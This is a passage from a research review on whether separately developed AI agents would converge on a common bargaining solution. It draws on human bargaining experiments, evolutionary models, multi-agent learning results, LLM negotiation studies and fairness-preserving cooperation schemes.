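Agents with some contact could try to build a shared description. In *Collaborative game specification*, Clifton (2021) proposes that AI systems with different private models report them to each other, combine the reports into one model and act on its solution. His example is a version of Chicken, in which each player wants the other to yield and the worst outcome is that neither does. Each agent observes the payoffs with its own random error and, by default, plays the equilibrium with the highest total payoff in the game as it sees it. Half the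 time they disagree about which equilibrium that is, so in a quarter of games neither yields.

Under the proposal, the agents average their reported payoffs and play the best equilibrium of the averaged game. This gives each agent an incentive to skew its report in its own favour. To discourage this, an agent refuses to combine reports that differ too much and goes back to its default. Clifton accepts that, as a result, agents will sometimes fail to agree on a model even in equilibrium. The systems' developers also still have to choose compatible priors and equilibria, and he is unsure how much the method would help if they did not coordinate.

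Agents with no contact cannot make the reports this method relies on. To average its model with B's, A would have to guess B's model, and B would have to guess A's. If A thinks B values every unit equally but B knows it doesn't, they will average different pairs of models.

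## What people, simulated populations and AI models converge on

Whether capable agents would converge on one division is partly an empirical question, but nobody can yet observe agents of independent origin dividing anything. The evidence comes from laboratory experiments with people, mathematical models of populations that learn from experience, and a little work on language models. People who bargain for money mostly settle on nearly equal pay, which often differs from the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they can't talk, even a slight conflict of interest often stops them from coordinating.

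### People who could talk

Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-Person Bargaining*, tested Nash's axioms on thirty pairs of male undergraduates who bargained face to face. Ten pairs had a dollar to divide, and all ten split it evenly. Another ten pairs divided a dollar under the rule that one player could not take more than 60 cents. All ten again split it evenly, as the Nash solution prescribes. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would have cut the restricted player's share to 37.5 cents, because the limit lowered his best possible result.

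The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, worth 2 cents each to one player and 1 cent each to the other. If we treat cents as utilities, the exchange rates only change the units, so a scale-invariant rule that splits a dollar evenly must also give each player 30 chips. All ten pairs instead gave 20 chips to the first player and 40 to the second, so that each earned 40 cents.

Players who simply wanted equal pay would also have ignored the 60-cent limit, because they could still take 50 cents each. The second result therefore may not favor Nash's independence axiom over monotonicity, as it appears to. The poker-chip results support the simpler explanation that players wanted equal pay.

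A defender of scale invariance can object that cents are not utilities. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) describes an experiment, first published in 1979, that avoided this problem. Players bargained over lottery tickets, and a player with 40 per cent of the tickets had a 40 per cent chance of winning a cash prize and otherwise won nothing. Because each player has only two possible outcomes, we can set the utility of winning at 1 and of losing at 0. A player's expected utility is then their share of the tickets, whatever their attitude to risk. The size of the prize affects only the units, so a scale-invariant rule should ignore it.

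The players communicated anonymously by computer. In eleven pairs, both players knew both prizes. In another eight, each player knew only their own. The table shows player 1's average share of the tickets minus player 2's, in percentage points.

| Prizes for players 1 and 2 | Limit on player 2's share | Both prizes known | Only own prize known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 and $1 | None | 0 | 0 |
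| $1 and $1 | 60% | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | None | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 60% | 21.6 | 2.5 |

The Nash solution predicts an equal split of the tickets in every case. When the prizes were unequal and both players knew it, the player with the smaller prize got many more tickets, though usually not the 50-point lead that would have equalised their expected winnings. When the players knew only their own prizes, they split the tickets about equally. Yet the feasible utilities, as Nash's theory describes them, were the same under both conditions. Roth and Murnighan (1982) later found, in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, that the outcome also depends on which bargainer knows both prizes and whether this is common knowledge.

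A defender of the axiom can still reply that these were the wrong utilities. If player 2 dislikes earning more than player 1, or player 1 dislikes earning less, their preferences depend on both prizes, so a player's share of the tickets no longer measures its utility. This reply might save the axiom, but two agents who have never been in contact would then each need to know how much the other cares about fairness, as well as what the other wants for itself.

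Concern about unequal pay can't easily explain the results of Roth and Malouf's follow-up experiment, in which players divided chips. In some games, each chip for player 2 used up as much of the stock as two chips for player 1, so player 1 could get up to 150 chips and player 2 up to 75, as both players could see. This only rescaled an ordinary division of 100 chips, so a scale-invariant rule that split those 50–50 should give 75 chips to player 1 and 37.5 to player 2. Yet players who knew only what their own chips were worth settled on nearly equal numbers, with average differences of 2 to 7 chips.

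People therefore tended to equalise whatever they could both observe. When they could observe both chips and money, they could equalise either. If 100 chips are worth 1 cent each to player 1 and 3 cents each to player 2, equal money requires a 75–25 split and equal chips a 50–50 split. In the games where both players knew their chips had these values, 37 of the 41 efficient agreements were at one of these splits or between them. Players who could talk were able to compromise. If two silent players each chose the split that paid them more, they would demand 75 and 50 chips, which is more than the 100 available, and get nothing.

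People don't always insist on equality. In another game that Roth and Malouf report, player 1 could have up to a 60 per cent chance of winning and player 2 up to 30 per cent, and raising one player's chance did not lower the other's. Equal chances would have meant at most 30 per cent each, which would have halved player 1's best chance without helping player 2. Seventeen of nineteen pairs chose 60 and 30.

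### Equal pay in Paris and Tokyo

These were small experiments with American students, but a larger one in two other countries had similar results. Navarro and Veszteg recruited 102 participants in Paris and 108 in Tokyo, nearly all students, for *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (2020). Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 imaginary hens, whose eggs they could sell for real money. The players could chat, exchange proposals and see what any division would earn each of them. The experiment included up to twelve situations, which differed in how many eggs each player's hens laid, what tax each player paid on the eggs and how many hens each would get without an agreement.

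When the two positions were identical, about 90 per cent of pairs divided the hens equally. Across all situations, equal pay was the most common agreement. The data supported efficiency, symmetry, independence of irrelevant alternatives and monotonicity, but not scale invariance. Equal pay satisfies both independence and monotonicity, whereas the Nash solution violates monotonicity and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution violates independence.

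In one situation, about 52 per cent of the agreements left someone worse off than if they had not agreed. Virtually every bargaining theory assumes that rational agents would refuse such terms. The first player's hens laid two eggs each and the second's laid one. Without an agreement, the first player would get 90 hens and the second 30, so they would earn 180 and 30 units of money. The Nash solution divides the remaining 30 hens evenly, for earnings of 210 and 45. Equal pay gives each player 100, which is 80 less than the first player would earn without an agreement.

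Participants rarely agreed to equal pay when it would have required one player to give up 62 per cent or more of what they could get without a deal. On average, agreements were closest to a rule called deal-me-out, under which the players split the money equally unless that would leave one of them worse off than no agreement. In that case, that player gets exactly what they would have received without a deal, and the other gets the rest.

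About 14 per cent of pairs failed to agree even with full information and a chat window. In 64 per cent of these failures, the player with the worse outside option refused to earn less than the other player, even when the other's first offer would have left both better off than no deal. The players evidently knew where they disagreed, so a lack of communication was not the cause.

The similar results in Paris and Tokyo are some evidence that equal pay is not just a local custom. But students in both cities grew up using money, which gives them an obvious common scale, and agents without a shared currency might have nothing comparable to equalise. More capable agents might also decide that equal pay is a mistake. Still, the evidence weighs against the idea that intelligent beings naturally arrive at the Nash solution when they bargain.

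### People who could not talk

Tacit coordination games are closer to A and B's situation. Two players each choose an option without communicating, and they get nothing unless their choices match. People are good at this when their interests coincide. According to *Focal Points and Payoff Information*, experiments have established that people successfully coordinate on an option that is better for both. They also do well when every option pays both players the same and something else makes one option stand out.

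In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) studied games in which one matching choice pays one player slightly more and another pays the other player slightly more. Even with a minute difference in payoffs, cues that had worked well when payoffs were equal lost much of their effect, and players failed to match much more often. Both players would still have been far better off following the cue than failing to match.

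Raising the stakes does not seem to help people coordinate when their interests conflict. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that people coordinated more often at higher stakes only if their interests coincided. When interests conflicted, players coordinated about as often as they would in an equilibrium where both choose at random. If A and B had to name the same solution, either Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky, and both chose at random in this way, they would match only about half the time.

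Crawford and colleagues favour an explanation based on level-k reasoning, which assumes that players reason about each other for only a few steps. In a simple version, a player who takes no steps names its favourite solution. A player who takes one step expects the other to do this and gives way, so A names Kalai–Smorodinsky and B names Nash. A player who takes two steps expects the other to give way, so it names its favourite. If A and B take the same number of steps, they never match.

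In the demand game, extra reasoning of this kind is less consistently harmful, but it doesn't help agents who reason alike. If both agents take an odd number of steps, both make the cautious demand and waste about five units. If both take an even number, each demands its favourite share and both get nothing.

Highly capable agents might still succeed if they recognise the cycle and look for a rule that ends it, such as always choosing the division with the larger product of gains. Crawford and colleagues note that traditional game theory relies on payoff-based criteria of this type, including Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance. But people's difficulties suggest that a criterion both players could calculate isn't enough, since each must also expect the other to follow it rather than choose their own higher-paying option.

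### Populations that learn from precedent

The strangers in the experiments had little or no history together, but populations that bargain repeatedly can develop customs. In *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining* (1993), the economist H. Peyton Young showed that a particular kind of learning leads to the Nash solution. His model has two populations, such as landlords and tenants. In each period, one member of each population plays the demand game. Each player looks at a random sample of the other population's recent demands and makes the demand that would have done best against that sample. Occasionally, a player makes an arbitrary demand by mistake.

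If agents make no mistakes, then once the recent record contains only demands for 50 units on both sides, nobody has a reason to demand anything else. The same is true of 70–30 and many other divisions, so the convention that emerges depends on early accidents. Mistakes can dislodge a convention, and some conventions are easier to dislodge than others.

Suppose that everyone in one population has A's linear utility, everyone in the other has B's square-root utility, and each person looks at 1,000 past demands. If the convention is 50–50, a B-type loses about 1 per cent of its utility by conceding one unit. It will therefore concede when slightly more than 1 per cent of the demands it samples are for 51 units, which takes about ten mistakes. An A-type loses 2 per cent of its utility by conceding a unit, which it will do only after about twenty mistakes, so the convention shifts more easily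 in A's favour. At 67–33, either side would need to see about fifteen mistakes before conceding, whereas every other convention can be shifted in at least one direction by fewer. When mistakes are rare, the populations spend almost all their time near this division in the long run.

Percentage losses balance at the Nash solution in Young's model, as they do in Zeuthen's theory and in the demand game with slight uncertainty. Young's model therefore adds less independent support for the solution than its very different setup might suggest, although it is still notable that agents with no interest in axioms would reach it.

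The result depends on how agents learn. If A-types look at twice as many past demands as B-types, persuading them to concede takes twice as many mistakes, and the stable division becomes 80–20. If members of the two populations sometimes trade places, both sides include people with square-root utility, who are the easiest to persuade. The percentages then balance at 50–50, so an equal split of the units becomes the stable convention even when the two populations have different tastes.

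A real population might also never get from its first convention to the stable one, because it must make a cluster of similar mistakes before it abandons a convention, and this can take a very long time when mistakes are rare. In work by the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf, agents who learn inductively from repeated play reach several different conventions in the same problem. Where the two leading conventions differ, the agents tend towards the egalitarian one, in which both gain equally. Together with Young's variations, this suggests that learning reliably produces agreement within a population, but that what its members agree on depends on how they learn.

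Agreement within each population is not enough for agents with no contact. Young's agents need a common record of past demands, which A and B don't have. His model could still help if two separate civilisations had each reached the Nash solution through long experience and took it to be the natural rule for strangers. But if people in one civilisation regularly changed roles and people in the other did not, the first might bring a custom of 50–50 and the second 66.7–33.3.

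To study how people acquire such conventions, Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues conditioned participants to use one of four bargaining solutions in a simple game of Nash's, then let them keep playing to see how stable the conditioning was (*Focal points and bargaining*, 1993). *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) reports that participants were harder to push towards the utilitarian solution than towards the others. This is weak evidence for a canonical solution, because ruling out one candidate still leaves several.

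### What GPT-4 preferred

Moore and colleagues asked people and language models to judge compromises between other parties. Participants read about three equally large groups and chose the best compromise from three proposals for a local health service, which might cut the cost of a medical visit or add years of life. In one scenario, one proposal would save the groups $1, $101 and $101, and another would save each group $51. The unequal proposal has the larger sum, $203 against $153, but the equal one has the larger product.

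When the two rules disagreed, people strongly preferred the larger product. When they saw only the numbers, they chose it in 116 of 216 responses (54 per cent) and the larger sum in 37 (17 per cent). With charts, they chose the larger product between 67 and 76 per cent of the time, even when the chart represented sums as areas, which should have encouraged them to choose the larger sum.

These results seem to conflict with those from Paris and Tokyo, where the Nash solution did badly, but the study did not test scale invariance, because all the groups in each scenario measured their gains in the same units, such as dollars or years. In the example above, the proposal with the larger product is also the equal one. Moore and colleagues compared the product with rules that subtract a penalty for inequality from the sum, and people preferred the product wherever the researchers could test the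 difference. At two settings of the penalty, however, the rules never disagreed in the study's scenarios. The participants were all American adults with nothing at stake, and people may approve of one rule as judges but use another when they bargain for themselves.

When the two rules disagreed, a June 2023 version of GPT-4 preferred the larger product even more strongly than people did. The cases in which both rules favoured the same proposal undermine this as evidence that human and artificial judgement converge. A model that was choosing the largest product should have picked that proposal almost every time, but in the main set of scenarios GPT-4 picked it no more often than chance, except when the prompt described how to calculate the product but not the sum. People without charts did only a little better than chance, at 42 per cent, but did much better with them. In scenarios with more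 varied numbers, GPT-4 beat chance under every condition.

Moore and colleagues conclude that something other than these two rules drove GPT-4's choices. It may have favored proposals whose numbers looked even, for example. Claude 3 performed similarly, and smaller models were closer to chance. These models are several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. They provide little evidence about whether a current model could calculate the Nash solution. None of the models was bargaining, so the results also don't show whether two models would make compatible demands.

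A more direct test would put models from different developers in the positions of A and B and ask each for a single demand, without letting them exchange messages. In some of the problems, equal units, the Nash solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution should each give a different answer. Researchers could then multiply one agent's utilities by ten, or describe the same options as sacrifices instead of gains, and see whether the demands changed. If the models agreed only when the wording resembled a textbook exercise, they would probably be recalling an answer.

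### Agreement from shared training data

Even if the models passed this test and all followed the Nash solution, shared training data could explain their agreement. Language models learn from overlapping collections of human writing, which contain far more about the Nash solution than about its rivals. Treutlein allowed that this could be because Nash published first, and models might favor his solution because of the same historical accident. Ten models that agreed because of shared training data would provide little more evidence of a canonical solution than one model would.

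Varying the problems would only partly help. A model that gave the same answer in unfamiliar settings would have learned more than a phrase from a textbook, but it might still have learned a general principle from human writing. The evidence would be stronger if systems trained without any text about bargaining or fairness, ideally by different methods, came to favour the same rule. Even these systems would reflect some of their designers' assumptions, such as that goals can be represented as a single number to maximise.

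Shared training matters less if we only want to know whether two particular systems would cooperate. If both learned to demand compatible shares, both would benefit, whatever the reason their demands are compatible. But developers can train models further on their own data and instructions, so two systems that learned from much the same text might apply different standards. And an agent that had never encountered human writing would have no reason to expect 66.7–33.3 because all our models converged on it.

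## What failure to converge would cost

Suppose A follows the Nash solution and B follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. A demands 66.7 units and B demands 38.2. The total is 104.9, which exceeds the 100 available, so both get nothing. If they swap rules, A demands 61.8 and B demands 33.3. Both get what they demand, and 4.9 units are left over. The agents can therefore lose the whole stock or less than a twentieth of it, depending on which agent follows which rule. The total loss is probably more likely, since it happens when each agent favours the rule that gives it more.

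If each agent instead picks one of the two rules by tossing its own coin, their demands match half the time, clash a quarter of the time and fall short a quarter of the time. About 26 units are lost on average. A can expect 47.6 units, although it could have guaranteed itself 61.8 by always demanding that amount.

The chance of a clash rises with the number of rules. If n rules each give A a different amount, and both agents choose among them at random, the chance is (n − 1)/2n, which is a third for three rules and approaches a half as n grows. It doesn't depend on how far apart the rules are, so two rules that differed by a hundredth of a unit would cause breakdown as often as two that differed by fifty units.

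### Agents who expect a mismatch

Capable agents would presumably anticipate that they might follow different rules and allow for it. Each can make a safe demand, which succeeds whichever rule the other follows, or risk a higher one.

| | B demands 33.3 (safe) | B demands 38.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A demands 61.8 (safe) | Both succeed, 4.9 units unclaimed | Both succeed, nothing unclaimed |
| A demands 66.7 | Both succeed, nothing unclaimed | Both get nothing |

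This is a game of Chicken, in which each agent gains by making the higher demand if it expects the other to play safe. Two of the three equilibria are the two solutions, and agents who knew which one to play would already have converged. In the third, both agents choose at random. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), which studies whether language models can coordinate without communicating, uses this kind of equilibrium as the baseline for agents who share no signal.

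A is willing to choose at random only if B plays safe with the probability that makes A's two demands equally good, which is 61.8/66.7, or 92.7 per cent. B therefore demands 38.2 about 7.3 per cent of the time. The same calculation for B gives 93.4 per cent, so A demands 66.7 about 6.6 per cent of the time. The chance of both happening at once is 0.073 × 0.066, or about 0.5 per cent. This remains an equilibrium when other demands are allowed. If A demanded 64, for example, it would fail whenever 66.7 failed and get less the rest of the time.

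Breakdown is rare here, but about 87 per cent of the time both agents make their safe demands and leave 4.9 units unclaimed. Each agent is indifferent between its two demands, so its average result is no better than its safe demand, exactly as if the 4.9 units in dispute had never existed.

| Rules in play | Units in dispute | Breakdown if each tosses a coin | Breakdown in the mixed equilibrium |
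| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky | 4.9 | 25% | 0.5% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal units | 11.8 | 25% | 2.4% |
| Nash and equal units | 16.7 | 25% | 4.6% |
| Utilitarian and egalitarian | 90.2 | 25% | 86% |

For agents who anticipate each other accurately, the loss from failing to converge depends on how far apart the plausible solutions are. If only the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions were plausible, A and B would lose about five units without a canonical solution. If the candidates were the utilitarian and egalitarian solutions, A and B would lose nearly everything.

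But the qualification about accuracy matters a great deal, because a small difference in what the agents believe about each other can greatly increase their loss. If each is 95 per cent sure that the other will play safe, both make the higher demand and get nothing every time, a loss of 100 units. If each is only 90 per cent sure, both play safe and lose 4.9 units.

### Learners trained separately

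Better learning algorithms would not remove the mismatch, because the choice of rule comes before the learning. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the choice between maximising the product of the gains and equalising normalised gains as "a choice of axiom rather than of optimiser". The 2021 experiments by Stastny and colleagues used small, simple learners, but they remain the most direct test of what can happen when designers choose different rules.

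Two of the four games used, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, have one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player collect red and blue coins on a grid. A player earns 1 for taking any coin, but taking a coin of the other player's colour makes the other player lose 2. They cooperate by each collecting only coins of their own colour.

In the other two games, the players can cooperate in several ways. One is a repeated game called asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, in which the players earn 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 and 2 if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently. Always choosing Bach gives the largest total payoff, and always choosing Stravinsky gives equal payoffs. Alternating between them gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the largest product. The fourth game is a version of the Coin Game. The players can collect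 some coins only by moving onto them together, which benefits one player more, but each can also take certain coins alone. The total payoff is largest if they always collect coins together. Under a standard that also gives weight to equality, the disadvantaged player can sometimes take a coin alone.

Some unequal games don't cause this trouble. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a choice between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second player prefers (1, 11), but (15, 10) has the larger sum, product and minimum, so no impartial standard would support that preference.

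One of the two algorithms was a form of tit-for-tat. It learns to maximise a given welfare function, a formula for how good an outcome is for both players together, and to punish a partner who departs from the welfare-maximising outcome. Some of these learners maximised the sum of the payoffs, and others maximised the sum minus a penalty for inequality. The second algorithm, LOLA, has no welfare function. Each LOLA learner takes account of how its own changes will affect what the other learns.

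In the games with one obvious way to cooperate, learners from separate training runs typically cooperated. The results for Bach or Stravinsky were much worse. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier draft from the same project, give the average payoffs over 40 runs or pairings:

| Learners in Bach or Stravinsky | Player 1 | Player 2 |
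| --- | --- | --- |
| Tit-for-tat, both maximise the sum, trained separately | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Tit-for-tat, both penalise inequality, trained separately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, one of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, trained together | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, trained separately | 1.30 | 0.70 |

The mismatched tit-for-tat learners failed in essentially every round because each kept choosing its own concert. The algorithm did not count the other learner's choice as a defection, so it had no way to respond.

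The LOLA result is in some ways more troubling, because nobody gave these learners different standards and they ran the same algorithm on the same game. Yet some runs settled on Bach, some on Stravinsky and some on alternating, and learners from different runs earned only about half as much as those trained together. This is some evidence against assuming that similar agents will share a solution, although nothing in the learners' training indicated that they would later be paired with a partner from another run.

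In the modified Coin Game, the loss from a mismatch depended on who held which standard, as it does for A and B. On a scale where 1 is the best result by either standard, one assignment of the two standards scored 0.12 and the reverse scored 0.92. The first score was probably lower because each player followed the standard that favoured it. The disadvantaged player took coins alone, and the other punished it for this.

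These experiments provide less evidence about the two leading candidates for a canonical solution, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky. The learners' standards both compare the players' payoffs on a shared scale, which neither solution needs. In Bach or Stravinsky, the two solutions both recommend alternating. The learners also fully knew each other's rewards, so the experiments do not test agents who start from different descriptions of the game.

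### Flexibility and its price

Stastny and colleagues proposed reducing these failures with norm-adaptive policies, which can follow different standards in different circumstances. Their version gives the tit-for-tat learner a set of acceptable welfare functions. The learner starts with one, and if its partner seems to be following another standard, it picks again at random from the set. It punishes only behaviour that no recognised standard would explain.

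Flexibility helped considerably. In Bach or Stravinsky, coordination failed only when the two players' sets had nothing in common. In the modified Coin Game, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91 when one player became flexible, depending on which one, and to 0.91 when both did.

But when one agent is flexible, its partner has an incentive to be inflexible. The earlier draft illustrates this with a simple protocol for Bach or Stravinsky, in which the players announce which standards they accept and use one at random from those they share. If both accept both standards, they average 3 and 1.5. If the other still accepts both, player 1 can raise its payoff to 4 by accepting only the sum, and player 2 can raise its payoff to 2 by accepting only the standard that penalises inequality. If both insist on their preferred standard, they get nothing. The players are again in a game of Chicken,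 this time over standards. In its mixed equilibrium, each player insists a third of the time, so they fail to agree one time in nine.

Stastny and colleagues call this a trade-off between exploitability and robustness. An agent that adapts to more partners cooperates more often, but it also concedes more to partners who refuse to adapt. They do not offer a way to avoid this trade-off. A and B could not adapt in this way either, because each would need to see what the other does and have time to switch. Without that information, they can only make the safe demand.

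### Language models that can talk

Concern about incompatible standards has carried over to language models. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, defines a norm conflict as a conflict in which agents' standards permit different actions or rank them incompatibly, and notes that these standards may come from different training data or developers. Recent experiments mostly let the models negotiate, so they measure how often agents fail when they can correct their demands.

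In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained over supply-chain deals with models from the other two companies. All 1,440 negotiations ended in agreement, but the models do not seem to have shared a view of the right division. Google's model kept 66.7 per cent of the surplus as a buyer, while Alibaba's kept 27.3 per cent as a seller. If these models had been unable to talk, their different expectations could have led to many incompatible demands.

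Failure was much more common in *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), where 330 of 1,080 trials ended without agreement. Agents with fairness-oriented objectives generally agreed more often than pairs in which both were aggressive. Agents agreed less often when traffic density was equal on both sides than when it differed. That would fit Schelling's view that an asymmetry can serve as a clue, though there could be other explanations.

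Different origins don't always make coordination harder. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) reports that when the agents' goals conflicted most, pairs of different models did better than pairs of the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini together achieved 79.8 per cent of the possible joint result, compared with 68.2 and 63.7 per cent when each was paired with itself. The 2021 learners showed the opposite pattern. But the 2026 models could talk and had several rounds, so they could recover from a mistake, which silent agents with a single move cannot do. Of the rounds that followed an overdraw of the shared resource, 83.3 per cent had positive scores.

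### What agents forgo if they never interact

Agents in ECL do not play the demand game. If they fail to cooperate, each keeps pursuing its own goals and forgoes the gain from cooperation. Treutlein models how large that gain would be.

In his model of two types with equal resources, let q be the probability each agent gives to another agent's belonging to the other type. If they compromise on the Nash solution and the returns to investment follow a square root, the gain over acting selfishly is √(1 + (q/(1 − q))²) − 1. Treutlein also considers logarithmic returns, which diminish faster. Working out his formulas for three probabilities gives these gains:

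| Probability given to the other type | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns, 100 units of resources | Logarithmic returns, a billion units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 1/8 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 12% |

With logarithmic returns and a billion units, giving half of one's resources to the other values reduces one's utility very little, and receiving the same in return nearly doubles it. Treutlein connects this to Eric Drexler's idea that when resources are vast, getting the gains from cooperation at all matters far more than getting a larger share of them. Under those conditions, an agent should be willing to accept almost any reasonable solution. With square-root returns and a low probability, the gains from cooperation are small, so an agent loses little by failing to converge.

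Even a large mismatch need not destroy these gains. In Treutlein's example of Alice and Bob, suppose each acts on its favorite efficient arrangement among those that leave neither worse off. Alice then spends 1.25 units on Bob's goals, and Bob spends 2.5 on hers. Alice gets 11.25 and Bob gets about 3.82, compared with 10 and 3.16 if they did not cooperate. This is the largest disagreement possible among those arrangements, yet Bob gets only about 0.05 less than the 3.87 he would get from an efficient arrangement that gave Alice the same 11.25.

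In other cases, players who agree on the solution can still fail to coordinate on how to carry it out, leaving one of them worse off than without cooperation. Treutlein describes two players who can each transfer utility between themselves at a constant rate, so that many combinations of actions produce the Nash solution of 1 each. If they pick actions from different combinations, they might end up with 2.5 and −0.5. Treutlein thinks the problem is unlikely to arise in practice, since it requires the players' frontiers to have straight sections with exactly the same slope.

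The larger danger for ECL may be that disagreement about solutions weakens the reason to cooperate. Treutlein has not modelled uncertainty about which solution others will choose. But suppose an agent gives the other type a probability of 1/4, and thinks only half of those agents share its solution and would respond in kind. With square-root returns, its gain would presumably fall from 5.4 per cent to about 1.4 per cent. Even a small effort to work out the compromise could then outweigh the gain.

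### What agents risk if they meet

Agents that do meet can lose more than the gains from cooperation, because they can fight. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which sets out work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the example of two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a contested resource. Verifying what the other has done takes time, so both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has too. Although they can communicate, the delay leaves them in the same position as agents who cannot.

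Each system could promise to withdraw its demand if the other has made an incompatible one, but DiGiovanni points out that this may not work. If the other system knows that the demand is revocable, it can exploit this by demanding more, so each may prefer to make its demand unconditional. Flexibility had the same drawback for the tit-for-tat learners.

Suppose that both systems value every unit equally and choose between demanding 60 and 40. In the mixed equilibrium, each demands 60 a third of the time, and they clash one time in nine. If a clash leads to a destructive conflict that leaves each system at −60 instead of 0, each demands 60 less often, and they clash only one time in 36. The average result is the same in both cases, because each system can still secure 40 by demanding 40. Together they lose the 20 units in dispute on average, regardless of how destructive the conflict would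 be.

That is reassuring only if the systems judge each other correctly. If each is confident that the other will settle for 40, both demand 60 and they suffer the full loss from conflict. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, two agents are negotiating over what values to give a successor. One demands a 50 per cent share no matter what, while the other demands 80 per cent and has committed to setting off a doomsday device if refused. Because these demands are incompatible, the second agent sets off the device.

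## How agents with different standards of fairness could still cooperate

The agents in DiGiovanni's last example could avoid the doomsday device without agreeing on what values to give their successor. Each could keep its original demand, as long as both had arranged for incompatible demands to lead to an ordinary struggle for control, which would leave both better off than if the device went off.

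Agents might therefore not need a canonical solution. They could keep their own views of fairness and still get much of the gain from cooperation, either by accepting deals that both consider somewhat unfair or by making their disagreements less harmful. Most of these proposals assume that the agents can inspect each other's code or make binding commitments, so they do not necessarily help A and B.

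### Accepting an unfair deal without rewarding it

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* uses a four-round prisoner's dilemma in which each agent scores 12 if both fully cooperate and 8 if they make no deal. Suppose X thinks (12, 12) is fair, with X's score first, while Y honestly thinks (11, 13) is fair. Under Yudkowsky's rule, X should accept less than 12 only if Y also gets less than 12.

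X should refuse (11, 13), because accepting it would give Y an extra point for holding its standard, and other agents would then have a reason to adopt similar ones. But X can accept (10, 11), because Y then gets less than the 12 it would have got by agreeing with X. Y can accept it too, because X gets less than the 11 that Y considers fair. Both still think the deal is unfair, but it gives them 5 of the 8 points that full cooperation would add to their combined scores, and neither has gained by skewing its standard.

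The rule doesn't require X and Y to share a scale of utility, because X only has to compare Y's score under the proposed deal with Y's score under the deal X considers fair.

Yudkowsky suggests that each agent prepare a list of deals it would accept, starting with the one it considers fair. In an example with larger payoffs, the list starts with (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98). Each step is more slanted against the agent that wrote the list, but also gives the other agent about a point less. If the other agent has a similar list, the two should be able to agree on a deal somewhere between their starting points, unless one of them has a very skewed idea of fairness. The smaller payoff penalises the other agent only if it can't make up the loss elsewhere. A seller does not penalise a buyer by offering half as many paperclips at an unfairly low price if the buyer can get the same offer from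 another seller.

A commenter on the post proposed a version that uses probabilities instead of intermediate deals. X accepts (11, 13) 80 per cent of the time and otherwise makes no deal. Y then expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as it would have got from the deal X considers fair. If X accepts only 75 per cent of the time, Y expects 11.75 and loses by making the unfair offer. The more unfair the offer, the less often X should accept it. To make Y lose by offering (9, 14), X has to accept less than two-thirds of the time.

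In the 100-unit example, suppose A proposes the Nash division, which gives A 66.7 units, and B considers the Kalai–Smorodinsky division fair. B should accept slightly less than 92.7 per cent of the time, so that A expects just under the 61.8 units B considers fair. B would refuse about as often as it makes its higher demand in the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, but here it refuses to discourage unfair proposals. Both agents get nothing when B refuses, so together they lose a little over seven units on average, more than the 4.9 they disagree about.

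### Giving each agent what the other thinks it is due

Stuart Armstrong, another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, proposed a variant with no random refusals. Each agent names the division it considers fair and receives the amount that the other's division gives it. If A names the Nash solution and B names Kalai–Smorodinsky, A gets 61.8 units and B gets 33.3. There is no breakdown, and only the 4.9 units in dispute are lost. Armstrong argued that agents cannot do better than this if neither may get more than the other considers fair.

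The variant needs a small change to handle the unusual case where each agent asks for less than the other would give it. If A names Kalai–Smorodinsky and B names Nash, for example, the awards would total 104.9 units. Armstrong also described the outcome as the best point that is no better for either agent than either of the two fair divisions. Under that description, A gets 61.8 and B gets 33.3 in this case too.

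A more serious objection is that the variant gives agents no incentive to be generous, because B gets 33.3 units whether it says that A deserves 61.8 or 5. One commenter imagined "pirates", agents who maximize their own gains but break ties by choosing the worst outcome for the other side. A pirate in B's position would award A nothing. Ordinary agents might do the same out of slight spite or through a small error. An agent could also threaten to change its standard without losing anything. Armstrong accepted this last point, but replied that every system is open to such threats once the agents can negotiate.

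Yudkowsky's rule prevents this by reducing the pirate's payoff when it is stingy, and even a tiny penalty is enough if the pirate cares first about its own payoff. Another commenter noted that Armstrong's variant is the special case in which the penalty is zero. A larger penalty gives other agents more reason to adopt one's own standard, but it also wastes more when agents honestly disagree.

### Fair sets

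Scott Garrabrant formalized these ideas in *Cooperative Oracles* (2017). Each player has a fair set, which contains every outcome in which it does not consider itself exploited, even if it is exploiting others. The players choose an outcome that is Pareto-optimal among those in everyone's fair set.

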